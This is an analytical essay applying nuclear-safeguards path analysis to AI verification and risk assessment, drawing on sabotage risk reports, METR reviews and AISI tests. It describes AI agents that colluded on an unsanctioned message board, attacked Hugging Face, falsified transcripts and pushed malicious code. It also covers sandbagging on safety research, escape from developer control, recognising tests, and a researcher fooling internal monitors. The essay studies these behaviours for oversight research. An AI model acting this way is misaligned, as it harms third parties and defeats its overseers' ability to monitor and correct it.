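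Goodall (2026), in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, told the Board on Australia's behalf that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the highly enriched uranium. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) describes a milder problem in Ukraine, where the IAEA could not verify some declared material for reasons outside the country's control. The agency withheld the broader conclusion for Ukraine but still drew the ordinary one, and it found no sign of a proliferation concern.

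If inspectors return to the Iranian stockpile, counting it may not show whether any was diverted. Suppose they find 400 kilograms. The missing 40.9 kilograms, at 60 per cent enrichment, would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It could be under rubble, scattered by an explosion or in a hidden enrichment plant, and the IAEA would have no seals or camera footage from the intervening months to help it determine which.

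## Applying path analysis to AI

Nothing in path analysis is specific to uranium or plutonium, so researchers can try it on other dangers, including those from artificial intelligence (AI). If governments agreed to forbid certain AI systems, path analysis could help inspectors work out how a state or company could train one in secret. It could also help assessors work out how an existing AI system could come to cause serious harm.

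The first question closely resembles nuclear safeguards, because inspectors would be looking for people who are hiding a project. In the second, the AI system itself may take the steps, and the company that built it usually makes the assessment.

### Where the comparison with nuclear inspections comes from

Developers train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Inspectors could count these chips much as they count fuel assemblies. Baker (2023) develops this comparison in detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Earlier researchers had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear arms control, but Baker found no work that looked closely at verification.

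According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, although weaker systems before them did. This record is limited evidence because there were only a few known attempts at serious violations.

Baker also looked at what led the IAEA to hidden nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency relied mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council. The list leaves out Egypt, where published documents gave the agency its first clue. The cases also provide little evidence about additional protocols, since almost all of them come from states without one in force. Still, inspectors monitoring AI would probably depend on tips too, and governments would again choose which ones to share.

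Several proposals borrow from the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international AI agency that would set safeguards standards and inspect data centres. The paper treats inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA's model agreement came about thirteen years after the agency's founding. It would limit inspections to the largest clusters of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against large-scale training, and it cites the IAEA's network of cameras and sensors.

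*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adapting design information verification by having inspectors visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes detecting secret projects elsewhere by tracking, for example, large payments for chips and the whereabouts of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could build them.

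### A worked example with chips

Suppose states agree to ban AI training above a certain size. As in the agreement that Baker imagines, they also declare every advanced AI chip, with its location and a unique identifier, and every machine that makes such chips. They may keep the chips only at declared sites or in transit between them. The IAEA's four link types then look like this:

| Kind of link | What the state or company does | Objective | What might reveal it |
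|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Removes declared chips from a data centre, a store or a shipment | Detect the removal of declared chips | Random checks of identifiers; cameras; inspectors present when old chips are destroyed |
| Undeclared import | Obtains chips from abroad without declaring them | Detect the undeclared import of chips | Chip factories' output and shipments; payments |
| Misuse | Trains a forbidden system in a declared data centre | Detect forbidden training on declared chips | Power use and other measurements of the chips' work |
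| Undeclared facility | Trains the system in a secret data centre | Detect undeclared data centres | Satellite images; purchases of specialised equipment; tips |

Baker lists the routes to a hidden stock of chips, with measures against each. Most of the evidence in the table comes from that list, but the objectives and the sorting by IAEA link type are adaptations.

A state that wants to avoid the declared data centres has to obtain chips and then run them somewhere secret. It can obtain them by diversion or import. It could also make them, either at a declared factory that under-reports its output or at a hidden factory. Together with misuse of a declared data centre, that gives

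(4 × 1) + 1 = 5 paths

from six links. Four of the paths need a secret data centre, so an objective to detect one is valuable. But it does nothing for the fifth path, which has only one step. With invented numbers, suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing diverted chips and a 30 per cent chance of finding the secret data centre. If the two are independent, they would detect that path 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65 per cent of the time. To do as well against misuse, they would need a 65 per cent chance of detecting the training itself.

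That is difficult because the same chips can also run finished AI systems, which the agreement allows. The draft treaty suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that they can run a system but not train a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes measuring power use to distinguish training from running a finished system. Baker relies on mechanisms built into the chips and says these mechanisms still need research, partly because companies and governments will not accept inspections that expose their data.

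### How many chips are significant?

Inspectors can check for diversion by asking to see randomly chosen chips, much as they would open cans in a plutonium store. Baker uses this kind of sampling to estimate how much inspection would be needed. If there were 2.5 billion chips in the world, a deliberately high figure, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 100,000, and about 580,000 a year for the same chance of detecting the loss of 10,000. The first number is lower than Baker's rough estimate of the items IAEA inspectors examine each year, and the second is a few times higher.

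The calculation depends on how many chips a violation requires. The physics behind the IAEA's significant quantities doesn't change, but better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result in AI. If the number of chips needed for a forbidden system fell from 100,000 to 10,000, inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips to keep the same chance of detection. An AI agency would therefore have to keep revising its version of the significant quantity. Baker makes a similar point about thresholds for computing power.

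*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. In the extreme case, they could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, and measures that focus on AI chips would miss it. Inspections confined to the largest clusters would be weak against distributed training for much the same reason that the Safeguards Criteria were weak against small undeclared plants.

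Another path is to steal a trained model, without doing any forbidden training. The model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can be copied without removing the original. This resembles secretly importing highly enriched uranium, a single step that avoids most of the fuel cycle, except that the uranium's owner would find some missing. Counting chips would not reveal the theft, so this path would need its own objective, such as detecting unauthorised copying.

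Baker tentatively considers the full set of measures highly reliable, with at least five layers of defence against hidden stocks of chips. But several layers could fail together if they depend on the same thing. Cameras and serial-number checks, for instance, both need access to declared sites, which inspectors can lose, as they did in Iran. Baker's methods have good precedents in nuclear inspections, but there is not yet an AI agreement under which to test them together.

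### Thresholds for one system at a time

The second use starts with an AI model that a company has already trained. One approach is to test the model separately in each area of risk and compare the result with a threshold. For example, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model and its tests, the US company Anthropic separately assessed the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions and the model's ability to automate AI research. On the latter, the company found the model well below the level of its human engineers.

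The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes thresholds. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code define tiers for each risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached.

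The code also requires something closer to path analysis. Signatories develop scenarios for each risk, use them to build a risk model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They gather information beyond the model's test results, through open-source searches, incident records and expert interviews. This is similar to what a State evaluation group does, although the Commission doesn't make this comparison. The code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, which could allow companies to do anything from carefully mapping how harm might come about to writing a few paragraphs.

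Safeguards specialists at the Joint Research Centre criticised the IAEA's estimates of path length. The Centre has also argued that assessments of systemic risk must go beyond capability tests, and it proposes combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks. The benchmarks add a second kind of test, but they do not necessarily show how one step leads to another.

Anthropic changed its approach partly because it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes an earlier commitment to write a report on every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard for a higher threshold in AI research, so that the company did not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capabilities. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*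 (2026), now has a chapter on risk reports, including their review by outsiders, and covers AI safety levels, the tiers of the older framework, in an appendix.

### Eight pathways to sabotage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The report on Opus 4.6 is close to one. It covers sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to interfere with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes harm caused mainly by people's bad intentions.

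Anthropic chose eight pathways that it considers "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give fairly high confidence that catastrophic sabotage in general is unlikely. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to come from these eight or from similar pathways that the same safeguards would address. The first six concern Anthropic's own use of the model, because a model is likely to get powerful access there first.

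Each pathway ends before a catastrophe, at an intermediate point such as compromised safety research that makes one more likely. An acquisition path likewise stops short of a finished weapon. The parallel is an interpretation, since Anthropic explains its choice in terms of catastrophic risk and not by reference to the IAEA.

For each pathway, the company estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest acts would be. It then rates the factors that make success unlikely. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rated the reasoning on each pathway in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The table compares the two sets of ratings.

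| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that help later models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
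| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate | Significant issues |
| Escaping the company's control and operating independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| Running undetected inside the company | Moderate, complex | Moderate | Weak | Sufficient |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
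| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderate | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |

Some pathways have further safeguards. Anthropic also relies on ordinary computer security to guard against hidden weaknesses in code. It runs automatic filters over much of its training data and checks samples by hand. As a safeguard against deliberately poor work, it cites the fact that people still take part in every critical piece of its safety research. It estimates that such sabotage would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time an experiment takes, but considers this weak reassurance because it expects to rely more on AI in future.

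Monitoring is never rated strong. The case depends heavily on evidence that the model does not have harmful goals, whereas the IAEA deliberately leaves a state's intentions out of path analysis. Assessors have more reason to consider intentions in AI, because a company can test its model's behaviour in thousands of simulated situations and the IAEA can't test a government that way. But a model that detects a test may behave better during it.

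### Shared assumptions

The ratings also depend on four general claims, which Anthropic uses across the pathways:

1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model has limited ability to reason without leaving a trace or to carry out complicated long-term plans.

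If the third claim is false, the second loses much of its value, and the eight arguments in the column on lack of inclination all become weaker at once. This is another example of a common failure, because the arguments for all eight pathways rest partly on the same tests.

A similar problem affects monitoring. Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because a few clear cases would lead the company to restrict the model and look for the rest. As an invented example, suppose a pathway requires 100 harmful acts and monitors have a 2 per cent chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, the company would notice at least one act

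1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 87 per cent

of the time. If the monitors miss a certain kind of act altogether, repetition doesn't help. The company acknowledges that a model might do poor work without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would leave the monitors nothing to find. It also had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end, and they did not cover every internal use.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

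METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also accepted that ruling out the eight pathways would indicate a low overall risk of sabotage. It was less satisfied with the supporting arguments and found significant problems with three of the four general claims. METR was unsure whether to agree at all with the third claim, about whether the model could hide its goals.

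The review raises two main objections. The first is that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests of its goals as tests, and that those tests missed some minor misbehaviour METR knew about. This fits the table, where METR found significant issues on exactly the three pathways for which Anthropic rated the model's lack of inclination as strong.

The other objection is that little of the evidence set an upper limit on what the model could do. It came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not think would reliably notice dangerous new abilities. METR was also more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a released model, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a new one.

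METR's reviewers saw more than an outside critic of the IAEA can. They read the report without its five redactions, judged whether those redactions were justified, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic assessed its own product, whereas the IAEA assesses states that have no say in its conclusions.

METR (2026) reports a later exercise that tested monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and planning, which would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The exercise gave evaluators some evidence about detection itself, which the IAEA lacks for hidden plants, although one determined researcher is a small sample.

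### Revising the map

Anthropic published a first report of this kind in 2025. According to METR (2025), it covered nine pathways and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic says preparing the report and having it reviewed led the company to substantially revise its threat models.

Reviewers can also find routes that an assessment has left out. In February 2026, Anthropic's wider risk report included a section on the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the section's overall argument misses the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. More evidence about the routes already listed would not have closed that gap, just as it would not make up for an acquisition path missing from the IAEA's physical model.

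The company's August 2026 risk report keeps eight pathways for models that act against their developers' intentions, and separately counts the harm that might come through any other route. It also has a separate category for misbehaviour that somebody has deliberately built into a model. These separate categories are useful for showing what the pathways leave out, but an estimate for routes nobody has thought of can only be a guess.

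The report also raised the overall risk from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. Six of the eight pathways could apply to such a model even if no customer used it.

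## Choosing between path analysis and separate tests for AI

Anthropic's sabotage reports start from the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the safety frameworks of leading AI companies focus instead on thresholds for what a model can do, and do not measure the risk itself. Companies often use benchmarks to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks as standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. In this section, a separate test is any evaluation of one ability or behaviour that assessors judge on its own.

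### Abilities that matter in combination

In a hypothetical case, an attack requires three abilities, and a company investigates any model that scores above 80 per cent on at least one of them.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Investigated? | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | 75% | No | 42% |
| Model B | 85% | 30% | 30% | Yes | 8% |

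If the steps are independent, model A is more than five times as likely as model B to complete the attack, but the company investigates only model B.

Something similar happens in real tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that even the expert puzzles "only test specific skills in isolation". AISI therefore also built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. But UC Today reports that it scored about the same as other leading models on one set of easier puzzles.

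Small differences in skill compound over a long chain. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish the chain 3 per cent of the time, and a model with a 96 per cent chance would finish it 27 per cent of the time. On tests of single steps, the two models would differ by only six percentage points.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives two more reasons to start with paths. An assessor can see which estimates are most uncertain, and therefore which further tests would be most useful. And if one ability enables several paths, the company can concentrate its safeguards on that ability, much as the IAEA gives priority to a step that many acquisition paths share.

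Path analysis also lets an assessor use evidence from outside the tests. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models are inclined to behave in a risk assessment it summarised in June 2026. It found that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when a task was hard. But it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An assessor could use both findings to judge how likely a model is to start down a particular path.

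### Scores that outsiders can check

Separate tests make it easier to compare models. AISI's results for its easier hacking puzzles go back to models from November 2022. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Trends are less clear in Anthropic's sabotage reports, because the company has revised both its pathways and its arguments. Other companies may also mean something different by "low" risk than Anthropic does.

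A developer that writes a path analysis chooses the paths, rates its own safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to make a "compelling case" that it has not overlooked any threat model with substantial risk. The review gives that developer's framework only 50 per cent for having outsiders validate its risk models. A developer would find it harder to argue that the risk is acceptable if it had missed a pass mark that somebody else set in advance.

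But test scores can also mislead. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes a model's measured ability, so a developer could get a reassuring score by setting a low limit. In July 2026 the institute also reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Separate tests leave less room for argument only if the developer cannot choose the conditions or change the pass mark after seeing the result.

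### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 the US company OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

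Tests of single agents could have measured their hacking skills, and perhaps their willingness to cheat on an impossible task, but not what they could do as a group. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The number of agents matters as well. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unsanctioned message board. Evaluators who test 100 agents separately would see this happen with a probability of

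1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = about 1 per cent

If a company then runs 20,000 agents at once, the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = about 86 per cent

and the other agents can join it.

Path analysis would have helped only if somebody had questioned whether the agents were isolated. The IAEA includes secret enrichment on every country's map, and an AI assessor could likewise include communication between agents on every multi-agent map, even when the developer says the agents are isolated. This is easy to recommend after the attack, and evaluators can now also write a separate test for such communication. The advantage of a map is that an analyst has to ask how each step could happen, including steps the developer believes it has blocked.

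Tracing how one step led to another also takes far longer than running a standard test. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. Even so, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks modelled on a procedure for making a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

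Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Tests of knowledge would have suggested a much larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems solved on a computer from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. For the laboratory trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core sequence.

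Observing the practical steps separately would also have suggested that AI helps, because the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Multiplying the success rates together could have made the prediction worse. If a path has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 60 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing the path roughly doubles, from about 8 to 17 per cent. The trial found no such gain. The exception among the 22 steps was completing a task in the core sequence, where the models often gave wrong advice. A path analysis that used optimistic figures for that task would have been no more accurate than the separate tests.

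The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models it tested are also more than a year old now.

The participants did not join the tasks into one continuous procedure, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A path analyst would add those steps to the map and could see how much the trial left out. But the largest error in the predictions came from treating knowledge as practical skill, which assessors can avoid under either approach by testing people in a laboratory.

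### Models that recognise a test

Later in July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with access to the open internet. The model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), the attempt did no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks to find out how common such behaviour was. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task and, when a model did not try, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

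| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
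| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

If passing depended on whether a model attempted delivery, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would get the same result. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might behave differently against an easier target. OpenAI's two more capable models did attempt delivery. An assessor using path analysis would ask what stopped each model, although the answer here depends on the models' reasoning, which may not be complete or honest.

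The low figures for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because the models may have become safer or better at recognising when their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) is being tested. Mythos 5 said it might be in such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

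Asking the models directly would not have settled the question, because in simulated replays of the original incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm a real person.

Neither approach solves this problem. Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that models could not reliably tell from real use, but it covers a limited range of scenarios. Evaluators can also treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much less reassuring.

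With path analysis, an assessor can at least calculate how much depends on the doubtful evidence. Suppose tests suggest a 90 per cent chance that a model will not attempt a certain path, and monitoring would stop half of any attempts. The chance that the model does not complete the path is at least

1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 95 per cent

If the model recognised the tests and the assessor discards their result, only the 50 per cent from monitoring remains. More tests of the same kind would not help, so the company should improve its monitoring or restrict what the model can access. This works only if the assessor is willing to discard a favourable test result.

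### Objections to path lists for AI

One objection is that AI has no agreed list of steps comparable to the IAEA's physical model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) catalogues tests of hacking ability, but an assessor cannot tell from these tests which steps an attacker needs. Physics also limits the ways to make plutonium, whereas an AI model could do harm through almost any system people connect it to.

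This is a good reason not to expect one map for all of AI. It is a weaker reason not to map hacking, where people have decades of experience and AISI could write down a 32-step attack. Models that act against their developers' wishes have a much shorter history, so the first lists would contain a lot of guesswork. Incident records could improve them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

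Assessors will also miss paths that nobody has thought of. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the behaviour in its July test was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The testers had believed they did not need to tell the models to avoid manipulating people. If they had listed paths beforehand, they would probably have left this one out.

Separate tests have the same gap, because somebody has to think of a behaviour before writing a test for it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the incident another way, by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Many paths involve sending data out, including paths nobody has listed, so a check on outgoing data can work even when the map of paths is incomplete.

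A map of AI risks may go out of date much faster than a map of a country's nuclear industry. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model could not complete a second simulation, based on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates that result to only about a month after the first evaluation.

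AISI finds that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months and the best model can now complete tasks that take a person five hours, a 20-hour step in a path will become possible in eight months, before the next annual review. But the steps of an attack change more slowly than models' ability to carry them out, so a company can keep its map of the paths and repeat the tests for each new model. Standard tests make this easier.

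The hardest objection to answer is that several safeguards may fail for the same reason. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A company that relies on transcripts to detect every step of a path can miss all the steps because of one such failure.

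Separate tests have the same problem, and assessors who never combine the results have less reason to notice that all of them depend on the same transcripts. On a map, the company can record what each check relies on and require at least one check per path that would still work if the transcripts were false. A limit on network access is one possibility, though OpenAI's agents got around the isolation that was supposed to separate them.

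### When each approach does better

Separate tests work well when a single ability is enough to cause the harm, because one test then covers the whole path. They are also better for comparing many models or making a decision within days. If no outsider will see a developer's reasoning, a fixed test with a published pass mark is easier to trust than a long argument.

Path analysis is worth the extra work when harm requires several steps, when many agents operate together, or when the case for safety depends on safeguards. Safety will depend on safeguards more often as models improve. Once every leading model can complete every step, tests of those steps no longer distinguish between models. AISI already expects this of tests on its simulated networks, which have no active defenders, and plans to build defended ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about whether the defences work.

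Outside reviewers also need to see the map and the evidence behind it, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report.

### Using paths to choose the tests

The two approaches can work together. A combined procedure might go like this:

1. An independent body publishes a list of paths for one area, such as hacking, and revises it after serious incidents.
2. Before testing a model, the developer and an outside reviewer agree how much risk is acceptable on each path and how effective the existing safeguards are.
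3. They work out which tests to run and what results the model needs. At least one test for each path covers many steps in sequence.
4. Every model also takes a fixed minimum set of tests under the same conditions, even if no path seems to require them.

For example, suppose the highest acceptable chance of an attempted attack succeeding is 2 per cent, and monitoring stops 80 per cent of attempts that would otherwise succeed. The model's chance of completing the attack without monitoring can then be at most 10 per cent, because 20 per cent of 10 per cent is 2 per cent.

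Ten test runs without a success would not be enough to show this. A model with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each run would fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time. To bring that figure below 5 per cent, the evaluators need 29 runs without a success.

If the reviewer thinks monitoring stops only 50 per cent of attempts, the model's own chance of completing the attack must be no more than 4 per cent, and the evaluators need 74 runs. A developer that exaggerates its monitoring can therefore face a much easier test, so the reviewer should ask for evidence such as METR's exercise inside Anthropic. If a model completes the attack in 30 per cent of runs, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's network, monitoring would have to stop more than 93 per cent of attempts.

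The fixed minimum of tests keeps results comparable between models and gives assessors a chance to notice mistakes in the map. AISI's July incident, after all, happened during a routine capability test. The minimum should include both single-agent and multi-agent runs, because OpenAI's agents did things together that none could do alone.

A fixed list can also become an end in itself, as the Safeguards Criteria did. To reduce that risk, the independent body could publish the purpose of each test beside it and replace tests that no longer serve their purpose. It would have to run the old test alongside its replacement for a while so that new models could still be compared with earlier ones.

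Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. Hacking is a sensible place to begin because evaluators already have tests that cover long chains of steps and can repeat them for each new model. Biology would be much slower, since one laboratory trial with 153 participants took eight weeks and still had too few successes to be conclusive.
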